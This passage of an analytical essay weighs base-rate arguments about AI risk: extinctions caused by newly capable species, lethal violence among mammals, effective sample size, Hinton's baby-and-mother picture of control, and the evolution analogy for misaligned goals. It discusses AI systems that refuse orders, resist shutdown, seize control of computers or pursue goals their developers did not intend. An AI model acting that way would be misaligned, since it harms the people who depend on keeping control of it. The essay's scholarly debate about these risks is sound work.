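A newcomer can cause extinctions even if it is incapable of caring about anything. Freitas-Groff mentions two other possible cases of a biological novelty causing mass extinction. Cyanobacteria, microbes that release oxygen, may have set off a "Snowball Earth", in which ice covered most of the planet, and burrowing worms may have finished off the soft-bodied Ediacaran animals. The figures for invasive mammals suggest the same thing on a smaller scale. Introduced predators drive birds extinct and introduced herbivores apparently don't, because of what each of them eats, and a cat on an island hunts for food as it would anywhere else.

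Counting extinctions can also miss hostility. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, describe two attacks by groups of chimpanzees on gorillas in Loango National Park in Gabon. The chimpanzees heavily outnumbered the gorillas both times, and infant gorillas died. Because gorillas survived as a species, the table still lists zero extinctions caused by chimpanzees.

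An extinction is weak evidence about motive, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hostile newcomer would exterminate 60 percent of the large species it met and an indifferent one 50 percent. Learning that a species died out would then multiply the odds that the newcomer was hostile by 60/50, or 1.2. Someone who began by thinking hostility and indifference equally likely would end up at about 55 percent for hostility. Stronger evidence would have to come from something that hostile and indifferent newcomers do at very different rates, such as pursuing animals that are neither food nor competitors.

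A base rate for taking resources, like one for extinctions, doesn't measure values. Freitas-Groff also estimates what share of the world's resources a newly capable species takes over, and for humans the answer depends heavily on what he counts as a resource. People use about 50 percent of the land. People and their domesticated species make up about 4 percent of animal biomass, the total weight of living animals, but only 0.016 percent of the biomass of all living things. An AI system that took the equivalent of any of these shares might oppress people, or it might use the resources within rules that people set.

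### Killing within a species

How often animals kill their own kind is closer to a fact about values, because it depends on how an animal treats others when it could do otherwise. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) compiled published data on more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of all mammal species. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths with a documented cause that were killings by a member of the same species.

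Killings by members of the same species accounted for an average of 0.30 percent of deaths across the mammals studied, with a standard error of 0.19, after a correction for how closely the species are related. Almost 40 percent of the species had such killings, which is probably an underestimate because little is known about many mammals.

The average rate for all mammals may be a poor estimate for a mammal outside the study, because bats and whales seldom kill members of their own species and primates often do. Gómez and colleagues dealt with this by using the family tree. They first measured how closely relatives resemble one another, with a number called λ (lambda). It is 0 if relatives are no more alike than species picked at random, and 1 if they are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the tree. For lethal violence, λ was about 0.60, so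 relatives are informative but far from perfect guides.

They then predicted the human rate from humans' position on the tree, without using any data on modern humans. The prediction was 2.0 percent, nearly seven times the mammal average, because humans come from an especially violent branch. The estimate for the common ancestor of primates was similar, about 2.3 percent. The share of people who died by violence in prehistoric bands and tribes did not differ from the prediction.

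This success is probably close to the best a species base rate can achieve. The family tree largely solves the reference class problem for mammals. Humans belong to several possible reference classes, including mammals, primates and apes, and the tree determines how much weight each relative gets. The same method can't be applied to an AI system, because an AI system has no place on the tree.

Even for humans, the prediction held only for a time. Lethal violence was above the predicted rate in most historical periods, then fell sharply in the modern and contemporary ages. State societies had less of it than predicted. Gómez and colleagues conclude that culture can modify humans' inherited level of violence. A forecaster who relied on humans' nearest relatives would also have trouble choosing between them, because chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close to humans but differ strongly in how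 much they kill.

The percentages also combine very different behaviour. Gómez and colleagues included infanticide, cannibalism, fights between males, maternal abandonment and accidental injury. A mother who deserts her young therefore adds to the same total as a male who hunts down a rival's offspring. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, object to treating aggression as one trait. They compared 100 species of group-living primate, including humans, and distinguished five kinds of aggression: mild aggression (threats, chases and bites that do no serious harm) within groups and between groups, the killing of adults within groups and between groups, and the killing of infants. Species with more of one kind of killing tended to have more of the other two. Mild aggression was only weakly related to any of the three.

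How much a primate species quarrels is thus a poor guide to whether it kills. The data on killing are cruder than the data on quarrels, because Majolo and colleagues could usually establish only whether a species had ever killed. "Dangerous values" in AI systems might be just as mixed a category. Rudeness, deception and seizing control of computers needn't rise and fall together, and a base rate for one wouldn't be a base rate for the others.

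### How many cases a thousand species are worth

A thousand species provide less evidence than a thousand independent observations would, because related species inherit traits from common ancestors. Lions and tigers are similar partly for this reason, so a biologist who has studied lions learns less from studying tigers than from a more distantly related animal.

*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) made this problem hard for biologists to ignore. In its worst case, forty species form two groups of twenty close relatives. A plot of brain size against body size for all forty may show a clear relationship, significant by the usual test, even though there is no relationship within either group. The whole effect comes from one difference between two ancestors, and Felsenstein calculates that the plot contains closer to three independent points than forty.

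Choosing species at random doesn't solve this problem. Felsenstein imagines two species that each split into a hundred nearly identical ones. Someone who draws fifty of the two hundred at random effectively has only two data points, without knowing it. He allows one exception, for traits that adjust to present conditions so quickly that ancestry no longer affects them. He doubts such traits are common, and a λ of 0.60 suggests that lethal violence isn't one of them.

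Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, meaning the number of fully independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. The simplest version is easy to derive. Take n species, each with variance σ² in the trait, and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent observations has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives

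m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The same correction is standard in surveys, where people who live on one block tend to give similar answers. Leslie Kish first proposed it on intuition, and *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) later derived it from a statistical model. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) gives the general version for species, which uses the correlation between each pair of species and reduces to the formula above when all the correlations are equal.

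If the correlation between species is 0.5, 450 species carry as much information as 450 / 225.5, or about 2, independent cases. If it is 0.1, they carry as much as about 10. As the number of species grows, the equivalent number of independent cases approaches 1 divided by the correlation but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, the eight great ape species are already equivalent to 1.8 independent cases, so the other 442 primate species together add about a fifth of a case.

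Real family trees are less uniform, but calculations on them give similarly small numbers. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, considered a tree of 49 mammals and a trait that drifts at random along its branches. For estimating the trait's value in the common ancestor, the 49 species gave as much information as 6.11 independent ones, and 15 well-chosen species did almost as well. She also proved that this effective size can't exceed kT/t however many species are added, where k is the number of branches leaving the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from root to tip. If two branches leave the root and the shorter is a third of the distance from root to tip, the limit is six.

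Lethal violence follows ancestry less closely than a drifting trait would, so the species in the mammal study provide more independent information than Ané's model implies. Bartoszek also points out that Ané's measure concerns only how well one can estimate an average. Related species can provide much more independent information for other purposes, such as finding out how a trait evolved. But a base rate is an average, so nearly the full penalty applies when estimating one from species.

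Shared ancestry makes the 0.11 percent for primates look much weaker as evidence that clever newcomers are usually harmless. The figure rests on 449 species that never exterminated anything, but most of them lack fire, writing and ocean-going boats for the same inherited reasons, so they may amount to only a handful of independent cases. The megafauna that died are not independent cases either, because they all met the same newcomer. In the two-level model, shared ancestry sets a floor on s, the uncertainty about natural selection's own rate, that more counting can't lower.

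### Lineages that left nobody to count

Biologists mostly study animal lineages that have survived, and survival may depend on the very trait they are counting. In a hypothetical group of a hundred new lineages, half are so reckless that they tend to ruin their own food supply. Nine in ten of the reckless lineages die out, compared with two in ten of the others. That leaves five reckless lineages and forty restrained ones. A biologist who surveys the survivors would find that 11 percent are reckless, though half of the original lineages were.

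This is survivorship bias. A newly built AI system resembles a new lineage more than an old one, because AI systems whose values lead to disaster have not yet had time to die out. Of the two rates, the 50 percent would therefore be the relevant one for AI, but it cannot be determined by counting living animals.

The bias could just as well run the other way. If aggressive lineages last longer because they drive out peaceful ones, surviving lineages will be more aggressive than new ones. If the death rates in the example were swapped, 40 of the 45 survivors would have the bad trait. Finding out which way the bias runs would require data on extinct lineages, and fossils preserve little evidence of temperament. Gómez and colleagues included Neanderthals in some of their models, but for most extinct mammals nobody knows what share of deaths were caused by members of the same species.

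Freitas-Groff's table has a version of this problem. He counts only living great apes, to leave out species that lasted a very short time, so his newcomers don't include Neanderthals and the other extinct relatives of humans. If he added ten of them that had caused no extinctions, the great ape average would drop from 6.25 to 2.8 percent. Neanderthals might also count as victims, because they disappeared after modern humans reached Europe.

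Humans can also observe only a history in which their ancestors survived, so a search of human ancestry will find that every newcomer failed to exterminate those ancestors, whether the danger was slight or enormous. Freitas-Groff raises this limit in connection with natural hazards such as asteroids, but it applies equally to dangerous newcomers.

### Babies, viruses and what counts as control

Hinton's argument rests on a much smaller count, in which the single exception is a baby's control over its mother. Rogelberg reports that Hinton called this "the only model we have" in August 2025, and TechCentral.ie reports that he was still repeating the idea in February 2026.

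Rabies looks like a counterexample if A controls B whenever A changes B's behaviour to A's advantage. The virus travels to an animal's brain and often makes it aggressive, and it also gathers in the saliva, so the animal's bites carry it to new hosts. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, also fits this definition, since it can make infected rats less afraid of the smell of cats. The gap in intelligence is far greater here than between a mother and a baby, because neither parasite has a nervous system. But flowers control bees in this sense too, and it would be little comfort to learn that people might influence a superintelligence in the same way.

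If control requires a decision about what the other party should do, the one agreed example, a baby's control of its mother, may fail along with the virus. Hinton could say, as he did about Covid, that a virus doesn't decide anything, but a newborn hardly does either. It cries when it is hungry or cold, with no plan for its mother. According to Zhao (2025), Hinton himself explains the baby's control by how evolution shaped mothers, who cannot tolerate the sound of crying and get hormonal rewards for nurturing.

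A definition between these two fits the baby better. A thermostat controls a furnace because it keeps signalling until the room is warm and then stops, much as a baby cries until it gets milk. A virus doesn't adjust its effects to what the dog does next. But a cat that miaows until somebody feeds it meets this definition, and so does a young cuckoo begging from a reed warbler, so the mother and baby are no longer the only model. The cuckoo is an awkward case for anyone who wants to copy parental instinct into machines, because soon after hatching it pushes the warbler's own eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the warbler goes on feeding it.

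People who worry about keeping control of AI usually want to be able to give a system an order it would rather not follow, and to shut it down if it refuses. A baby can do neither to its mother. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton's slogan that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". So Hinton concedes that the baby lacks this kind of control. Its safety depends on its mother continuing to care, and sometimes she stops. Gómez and colleagues included deaths from maternal abandonment in their count of lethal violence.

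No sensible definition of control seems to leave exactly one example, because one loose enough to include the baby also includes millions of parasites and house cats. This undermines "almost never" as a frequency. To turn the remark into a base rate, someone would have to list the pairs in which a less intelligent party could have controlled a more intelligent one, and decide whether each baby, each cat and each infected rat is a separate case. The examples don't refute Hinton's proposal, though. In all of them, the less intelligent party gets its way through responses the other already has, without outthinking it, and Hinton wants developers to arrange roughly that.

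## The single case of human evolution

Unlike the counts of extinctions and killings, the evolution argument is directly about what a creature wants, but it has only one case to work from. It has six steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised genetic fitness.
2. Humans acquired drives, such as a taste for sweetness and a desire for sex, that raised fitness in the conditions their ancestors lived in.
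3. Those conditions changed, largely because humans invented things.
4. The drives remained, and people now satisfy them in ways that add nothing to fitness, for instance with sweeteners and contraception.
5. Developers also favour behaviour that does well on some measure, so an AI system will acquire drives that do well on that measure during training.
6. When the system becomes more capable, it will satisfy those drives in ways its developers would not want.

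Steps 1 to 4 describe human history, and steps 5 and 6 apply the finding to machines. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrates the history with Oreos and Doritos. Contraception is a better example because it directly affects fitness, whereas someone who eats mostly Doritos can still have many children.

### From a possibility to near certainty

In the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution had given humans any motive besides genetic fitness. A woman with only that motive would look after her grandchildren until illness made her a net drain on the family's resources, and would then kill herself. Yudkowsky noted that humans have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope later used this point against the argument from human evolution, because AI systems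 do encounter human values during training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced technical terms for the idea. It distinguishes an outer process that searches for a good system, such as natural selection or gradient descent, from an inner system that does its own searching, such as a human brain making plans. The inner system's goal may differ from the standard the outer process applied. The paper uses human evolution to illustrate this possibility, and draws on machine learning to explain why it might or might not occur.

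In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that drives failed to match fitness in human evolution, the only known case, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect another mismatch. He also thought the timing was a bad sign. Farming didn't immediately separate people's drives from fitness. That happened late, with a burst of new technology that included contraception, and much too fast for natural selection to respond.

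Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident still in their 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, they add that human values also depended on culture. The book's chapter on evolution opens with two aliens trying to predict the future of some apes on the savannah. To get it right, the aliens would also have had to foresee that the apes' descendants would form a society and argue about morals.

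Over eighteen years the conclusion grew from a possibility into a near certainty, while the evidence from evolution remained one species, so the additional confidence has to come from somewhere else. Even if an AI system's preferences are "impossible to predict", it doesn't follow that the system is "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned". Nobody can predict which card a stranger will draw from a pack, but a heart is unlikely only if the pack contains few hearts. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise, that very few of the preferences an AI system might develop would leave people alive and well. We can't infer that proportion from the history of one species.

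### How to score humanity

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he measures a species' success by its population, and estimates that humans have been more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape species. He compares the feared outcome of AI, human extinction, to a species becoming so intelligent that it stops reproducing and dies out. This hasn't happened to humans, even though some forms of contraception are at least 5,000 years old. If it were common, he would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of intelligent dinosaurs or other species that died out this way, but they have found none.

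The missing ruins are poor evidence because, as one of Cannell's readers pointed out, they may only mean that such intelligence rarely evolves. If humans are the only species to have reached this stage, no other species has had the chance to fail.

Another reader objected to measuring success by population size, because natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether the population grows or shrinks. For example, suppose carriers of some gene always leave 10 percent more young than non-carriers, but the gene's spread gradually makes the whole population less fertile, by 30 percent once every animal carries it. The gene still spreads to every animal, because carriers leave more young than non-carriers at each stage. By the end, each animal leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 times as many young as its ancestors did, and the species may be on its way to extinction.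 On this view, selection wasn't favouring a large population, and humans fail because they knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes.

Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, since humans score well above zero on any reasonable one. He probably overstates how much selection between species matters, as most selection takes place within populations. But he is right that humans have not so far been a total failure on any ordinary measure, and the warnings about AI are about total failure.

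*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, counts humans as a partial success for a different reason. Biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of, and the post argues that natural selection concerns the unit of heredity. If selection favoured DNA as such, animals ought to fill their cells with spare copies of it, which would take almost no resources. Yet human red blood cells don't even keep their nuclei. Selection instead favours the spread of heritable traits, and most people want a future containing many people who resemble them.

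Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the distinction that the post rejects. In *A lot of people want kids*, another part of their supplement, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, making the person immune to illness and longer-lived without changing their personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and conclude that people like having children and families but don't care about genetic fitness. This conclusion depends on whether the new machinery would pass the parents' traits on to grandchildren, which they don't specify. If it did, everything that selection favours would continue in another material. The example shows a mismatch only if the treated children could pass nothing on and their parents were still thrilled. Adoption is a less futuristic example, since many people love and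 raise children who inherited none of their traits.

Some of their other evidence doesn't depend on DNA. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. One of Cannell's readers put the world average at 2.3 children per woman. Women among the Hutterites, a farming community in North America, averaged about ten in the mid-twentieth century, so people today have far fewer children than they could. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes human reproduction as much better than chance and much worse than the best achievable, and says that whether this counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation.

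The post's author suspects that a stronger desire for children might have backfired, because people with weaker reproductive drives had time for other things and eventually built an industrial civilisation that fed billions. The commenter replied that nobody could measure this. If true, it explains why selection produced our drives, but it doesn't remove the mismatch now. A rich person who wanted thirty descendants could afford them without setting back civilisation.

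The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* proposes a different description of what selection favoured. A farmer who breeds cows for milk is strictly breeding them for fitness on a farm, but people say that the farmer selects for milk. By the same convention, nature selected humans for mating, hunting, making allies and avoiding disease, and humans do want those things. A process can have more than one description, but someone who chooses the description after seeing the result can count any outcome as a success. Anyone using this approach would therefore have to choose the description in advance, as a developer does when writing down what an AI system is for.

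In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares tries to separate two claims. The first is that humans aren't trying to maximise genetic fitness. He thinks this should be uncontroversial, and that it is compatible with people loving their children. To support it, he imagines an offer to kill you and reuse your atoms in a being that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Someone who wanted only genetic fitness would consider this an excellent offer, but almost everyone would refuse it. The second claim, which he considers more debatable, is that an AI system that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would produce a bad future. He believes this too, because a small difference between two goals tends to grow when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme.

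Most of the people in this dispute agree about what humans do. They disagree about the standard.

| Standard for a match | How humans do so far |
|---|---|
| They want genetic fitness for its own sake | Almost nobody does |
| They have as many descendants as they could | Far below what is possible |
| They want children and descendants like themselves | Most do |
| The species survives and multiplies | Far better than other apes |

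People worried about extinction should care most about outcomes, so Cannell's standard, in the last row, seems closest to what is at stake with AI. An AI system could want something odd for its own sake and still do no harm. But Cannell scores humanity partway through its history, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what an AI system does after its abilities have grown enormously. The human equivalent of that stage may still be to come. Cannell objects that it is circular to count a predicted human failure as evidence, and he is right that parents' future enthusiasm for children without DNA is only a prediction. We also can't tell from the current human population, though, whether humans will eventually fail by his standard.

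A further comment on Cannell's post explains why the record can't settle the matter. Human history so far looks the same whether selection's "objective" was copies of DNA molecules, copies of the same information in any material, or many other things. If people one day move their minds into computers, they will score zero on the first objective and perhaps extremely well on another.

### What one case can yield

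Suppose we could agree on a score. A standard way to get a probability from very few cases is the rule of succession, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an outcome has occurred in k out of n cases, the rule gives the probability that it will occur next time as

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Humans are the only case, so n is 1. The chance of a mismatch in the next case is 2/3 if humans count as a mismatch and 1/3 if they don't.

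Let p be the rate at which optimising processes produce mismatched minds. The rule starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. Observing one mismatch weights each value in proportion to p, so the probability density becomes 2p. The average is then the integral of p × 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

A forecaster may start with a different opinion, which we can represent as imaginary earlier cases added to the real one. Laplace's starting point is equivalent to one imaginary mismatch and one imaginary match.

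| Imaginary cases at the start | Before humans | Humans a mismatch | Humans a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mismatch, 1 match | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Half of each | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 9 mismatches, 1 match | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| 1 mismatch, 9 matches | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Depending on how they score humanity, somebody who starts at 90 percent ends at 91 or 82, and somebody who starts at 10 percent ends at 18 or 9. In both cases, the starting opinion almost entirely determines the final one. A person with no firm opinion moves much further, but the direction depends entirely on how they score humanity.

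Changing the score also changes which outcome the probability refers to. If humans are a mismatch because they don't want fitness for its own sake, then 2/3 is the chance that the next mind won't want its training objective for its own sake. A kind assistant that never thought about its training score would count as a mismatch. If humans are a match because they have survived and multiplied, then 1/3 is the chance that the next mind will be a total failure from its makers' point of view. The two figures don't conflict. But quoting 2/3 as the chance that AI will be dangerous combines the score from one standard with the outcome from another.

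Both figures also assume that machine training has the same rate of mismatch as natural selection, so that τ, the spread between kinds of process, is zero. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the two rates are the same, and would otherwise keep her estimate at 50 percent, counting humans as a mismatch raises it to 58 percent, not 67. She can't strengthen it by counting eight billion people separately, because they all inherited their drives from the same ancestors.

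Some people doubt that the human case points towards danger at all. If humans wanted only to copy their own genes, one could argue by analogy that AI systems will want only to preserve their own parameters, which would be just as alarming. If either outcome could be read as a warning, the actual outcome is weak evidence of danger. A defender of the warning could reply that genes correspond to the training objective, not the parameters, so humans who pursued fitness would have been reassuring. Nothing in biology determines which correspondence is right.

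This arithmetic does not affect the weaker conclusion that a process selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that conclusion, and so do Cannell's more sceptical readers.

The same author would go no further, because better evidence is now available. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for a forecast about the next war. Using that figure to estimate casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war would be absurd, because we have a great deal of direct information about it. The author grants that a broad analogy with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, before anybody could study capable AI systems. Preferring direct evidence seems right for the systems that exist. A superhuman system is more like the next war, because nobody can study it yet, but existing AI systems are still a better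 guide to it than a broad analogy with evolution.

### One support among several

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks evolution is a good way to explain to a layperson that training doesn't automatically produce what developers want, but a bad guide to how hard the problem is. Evolution had no goal of making creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas developers will be trying to make AI systems that pursue the intended goals in such conditions, and can test and correct them along the way. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it and check how things were going.

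Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument when criticising it. On Gillen's reading, the evolutionary analogy and several examples from AI support only the claim that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. This shows that the task requires competence. The book's pessimistic conclusion depends on the further premises that some complications are hard to detect and repair, and that some may appear only after a system has thought for a long time, revised its own goals or built other AI systems.

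Others doubted that many readers would find this structure in the book. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, for example, calls the comparison with natural selection the book's primary argument against training by gradient descent. Gillen's version is easier to defend, but it relies much less on evolution. If he is right, a reader who gave up the analogy would lose one reason to think training is unpredictable, and could replace it with examples from AI. A reader who accepts the analogy still needs evidence that developers can't find and fix the complications, and human evolution provides none, because nobody was trying to fix the complications that arose in it.

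### Upbringing and changed descendants

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the automation company Mechanize, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have chosen the wrong case. They think how a person grows up is a better comparison, because human learning, like gradient descent, acts directly on the network that produces behaviour. They write that in that case you do get what you train for. For example, someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

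Human learning does also form values, and it has the advantage of billions of instances. But the example of people raised to reject charging interest was hand-picked, and it is less clear-cut than it looks. Medieval Christians were also raised to think that charging interest was wrong, yet some of their bankers collected it by disguising loans as currency exchanges. Estimating a rate would require counting how often upbringing succeeds and fails, and finding out how the failures turn out.

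Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions that anyone can check before a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that friendly behaviour in a system trained to be friendly is little evidence of its motives, since many motives would produce it. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

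The cookie example works because people know a great deal about colleagues, including that almost none are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superhuman AI systems. If friendly behaviour is equally likely under both hypotheses, observing it doesn't change the probability, so the starting probability still needs a justification. Human evolution alone can't justify the high one Yudkowsky and Soares argue for, nor can the cookie example justify the low one Barnett and colleagues argue for.

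The economist Robin Hanson thinks the argument proves too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published on his blog Overcoming Bias the day the book came out, he argues that it applies to any descendants who change, not only machines. Training and selection will change future humans too. He divides them into a small group, "us", and a much larger group, "them". If nobody can predict what changed creatures will want, and creatures with unpredictable wants kill those weaker than themselves, then "they" will kill "us". By this reasoning, people ought to prevent their own descendants from changing.

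Some people Hanson spoke to answered that AI might change faster than human descendants would, or that human desires are less pliable than those of machines. He replies that cultural change can also be fast, and that culture makes humans quite pliable. He also doubts that we can learn nothing from a mind's training about what it will want later, or that people must exert all their influence early on. People might instead have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do.

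A commenter on Hanson's post compares the future to the design of an engine. The commenter argues that random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, while changes by a competent engineer need not, and that only careful people who value joy can be expected to create others who do. This answers Hanson to the extent that people guide how their descendants change. But nobody planned the shift in values from hunter-gatherers to modern city dwellers, and most city dwellers don't regard it as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that hunter-gatherers and city dwellers have nearly the same brains, so their values could differ only so much. That reply depends on how different an AI system's mind would be from a human one, which we can't learn from the evolution of humans from other apes.

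## Natural selection, machine training and human learning compared

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may well have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several of them have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites this as an argument that gives its conclusion very little support. These similarities do little to explain why the Earth has life.

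Comparisons between evolution and AI training often rest on two similarities. Both processes make an enormous number of small changes and keep the ones that score well, and both can produce a complicated mind that nobody designed by hand. These similarities matter only if they explain why human wants differ from what selection favoured.

### When a finding transfers

The philosopher Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two things compared, such as the Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations hold within one of them, such as whatever connects having a moon with supporting life. She set three requirements for a scientific analogy:

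- The two things resemble each other in observable ways, which she called material analogy.
- The vertical relations in the better-known thing are causal.
- Nobody has shown that the other thing lacks its essential properties and causal relations.

Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. In Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

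All three requirements are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and attraction to metal points. Which differences are essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn.

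Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy starts with the vertical relations, which connect features to outcomes within each domain. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome, and no known reason why that connection would fail in the target. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. Someone who suspects that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area should check whether the ideas in the proof for rectangles have counterparts in three dimensions. Counting the ways boxes resemble rectangles would not help.

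John Stuart Mill wanted to judge analogies by counting similarities. He thought that if two things agreed in nine of ten known properties, there was a 90 percent chance that they would agree in the next one. But an extra similarity can weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might once have had life. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for the earlier Mars because cold makes life harder.

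Toxicologists face a version of this problem. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody can ethically feed them to people to find out which animal humans resemble. To know that rats are a good model, researchers seem to need to know already how aflatoxins work in humans, in which case they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who discussed this case in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, called this the extrapolator's circle.

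His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the animal, then compare it with the human chain only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. According to Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the first stage of breaking down aflatoxins was similar in rats, mice and humans, though faster in mice. In the second stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rat livers and human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of mutation. So the rat was the better model, which nobody could have discovered by comparing each rodent's overall resemblance to humans.

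*Models and mechanisms*, the paper that proposed this method, required any account of extrapolation to work even when the two populations differ in causally relevant ways. Steel's method meets that requirement, but its conclusions are limited. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that his main theorem supports only the conclusion that a cause raises the risk in the target population. The theorem applies if at least some members of that population have the mechanism intact and the mechanism has no branches with opposing effects. A toxicologist could use it to conclude that aflatoxins cause some human cancers, but not to estimate how many. An argument about AI would similarly support only the conclusion that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another.

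A base rate needs more. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a rate measured in one population can be recalculated for another, which they call transportability. Their method starts from a diagram of causes, on which researchers mark every place where the two populations may differ. Suppose that a drug cures 80 percent of young patients and 40 percent of old ones in a trial, and that the trial city differs from a second city only in how old its people are. Then

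rate in the new city = Σ (cure rate at each age in the trial × share of that age in the new city).

If a drug cures 80 percent of young patients and 40 percent of older ones, it will cure 70 percent of patients in a trial city where three-quarters are young. In a city where only a quarter are young, it should cure 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40, or 50 percent. But if people in the second city also process the drug differently, and nobody knows how, no reweighting of the trial's results will give that city's cure rate.

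These accounts suggest one test for the argument from species, which is whether AI systems share the causes that produced the outcome in species. If they share some of them, the outcome is worth looking for. But using its frequency among species to estimate its probability in AI systems requires knowing how strongly each cause operates in both.

### Three processes side by side

Applying the test to AI means comparing machine training with at least two other processes, because natural selection shaped the human species and each person then learns during their lifetime.

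| | Natural selection | Human learning | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene variant is | Connections between brain cells | The model's weights |
| Signal | How many descendants an animal leaves | Failed predictions, and rewards such as pleasure and pain | Error in predicting text, then scores for answers and tasks |
| Route to behaviour | Genes build a brain, which then has to learn | Alters the circuits that produce behaviour | Alters the weights that produce behaviour |
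| What the learner encounters | Genes store nothing of what an animal sees | One life, plus what other people pass on | A vast body of human writing, then tasks set by developers |
| Who can inspect and correct it | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the person, who cannot see the connections | Developers, who can stop, copy, test and retrain it, but only partly understand the weights |

In the first three rows, training a model is closer to human learning than to natural selection. In the last row, it differs from both. A developer can put the same model through many invented situations and return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong, whereas a parent can raise each child only once.

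Natural selection differs most from machine training and human learning in how it produces behaviour. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, points out that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that only a fraction of it could encode knowledge. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain, has more than 100 trillion connections. Byrnes later acknowledged great uncertainty about how much information they store, but he still thinks it is clear that people learn nearly everything they know after conception. A genome that small can't hold a finished set of opinions, so selection can only shape a learner and a set of rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness and the pain of injury. The learner then forms its own values from what it encounters.

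So evolution works on two levels, and AI training has no obvious second level. Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that programmers write to train a system, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained system. Natural selection then corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code.

He thought the comparison with evolution would hold only if an automatic search found the mind, the search did the design work instead of tuning a few settings, and the mind then worked without further help from the search. He doubted that all three conditions would be met, though he didn't claim that AI could never arise as human intelligence did. Engineers who copy nature usually work differently. The Wright brothers, for example, studied soaring birds but didn't use an evolutionary search to design their aeroplane. People had also invented every successful learning algorithm.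 He expected advanced AI to keep learning as it worked, like a person.

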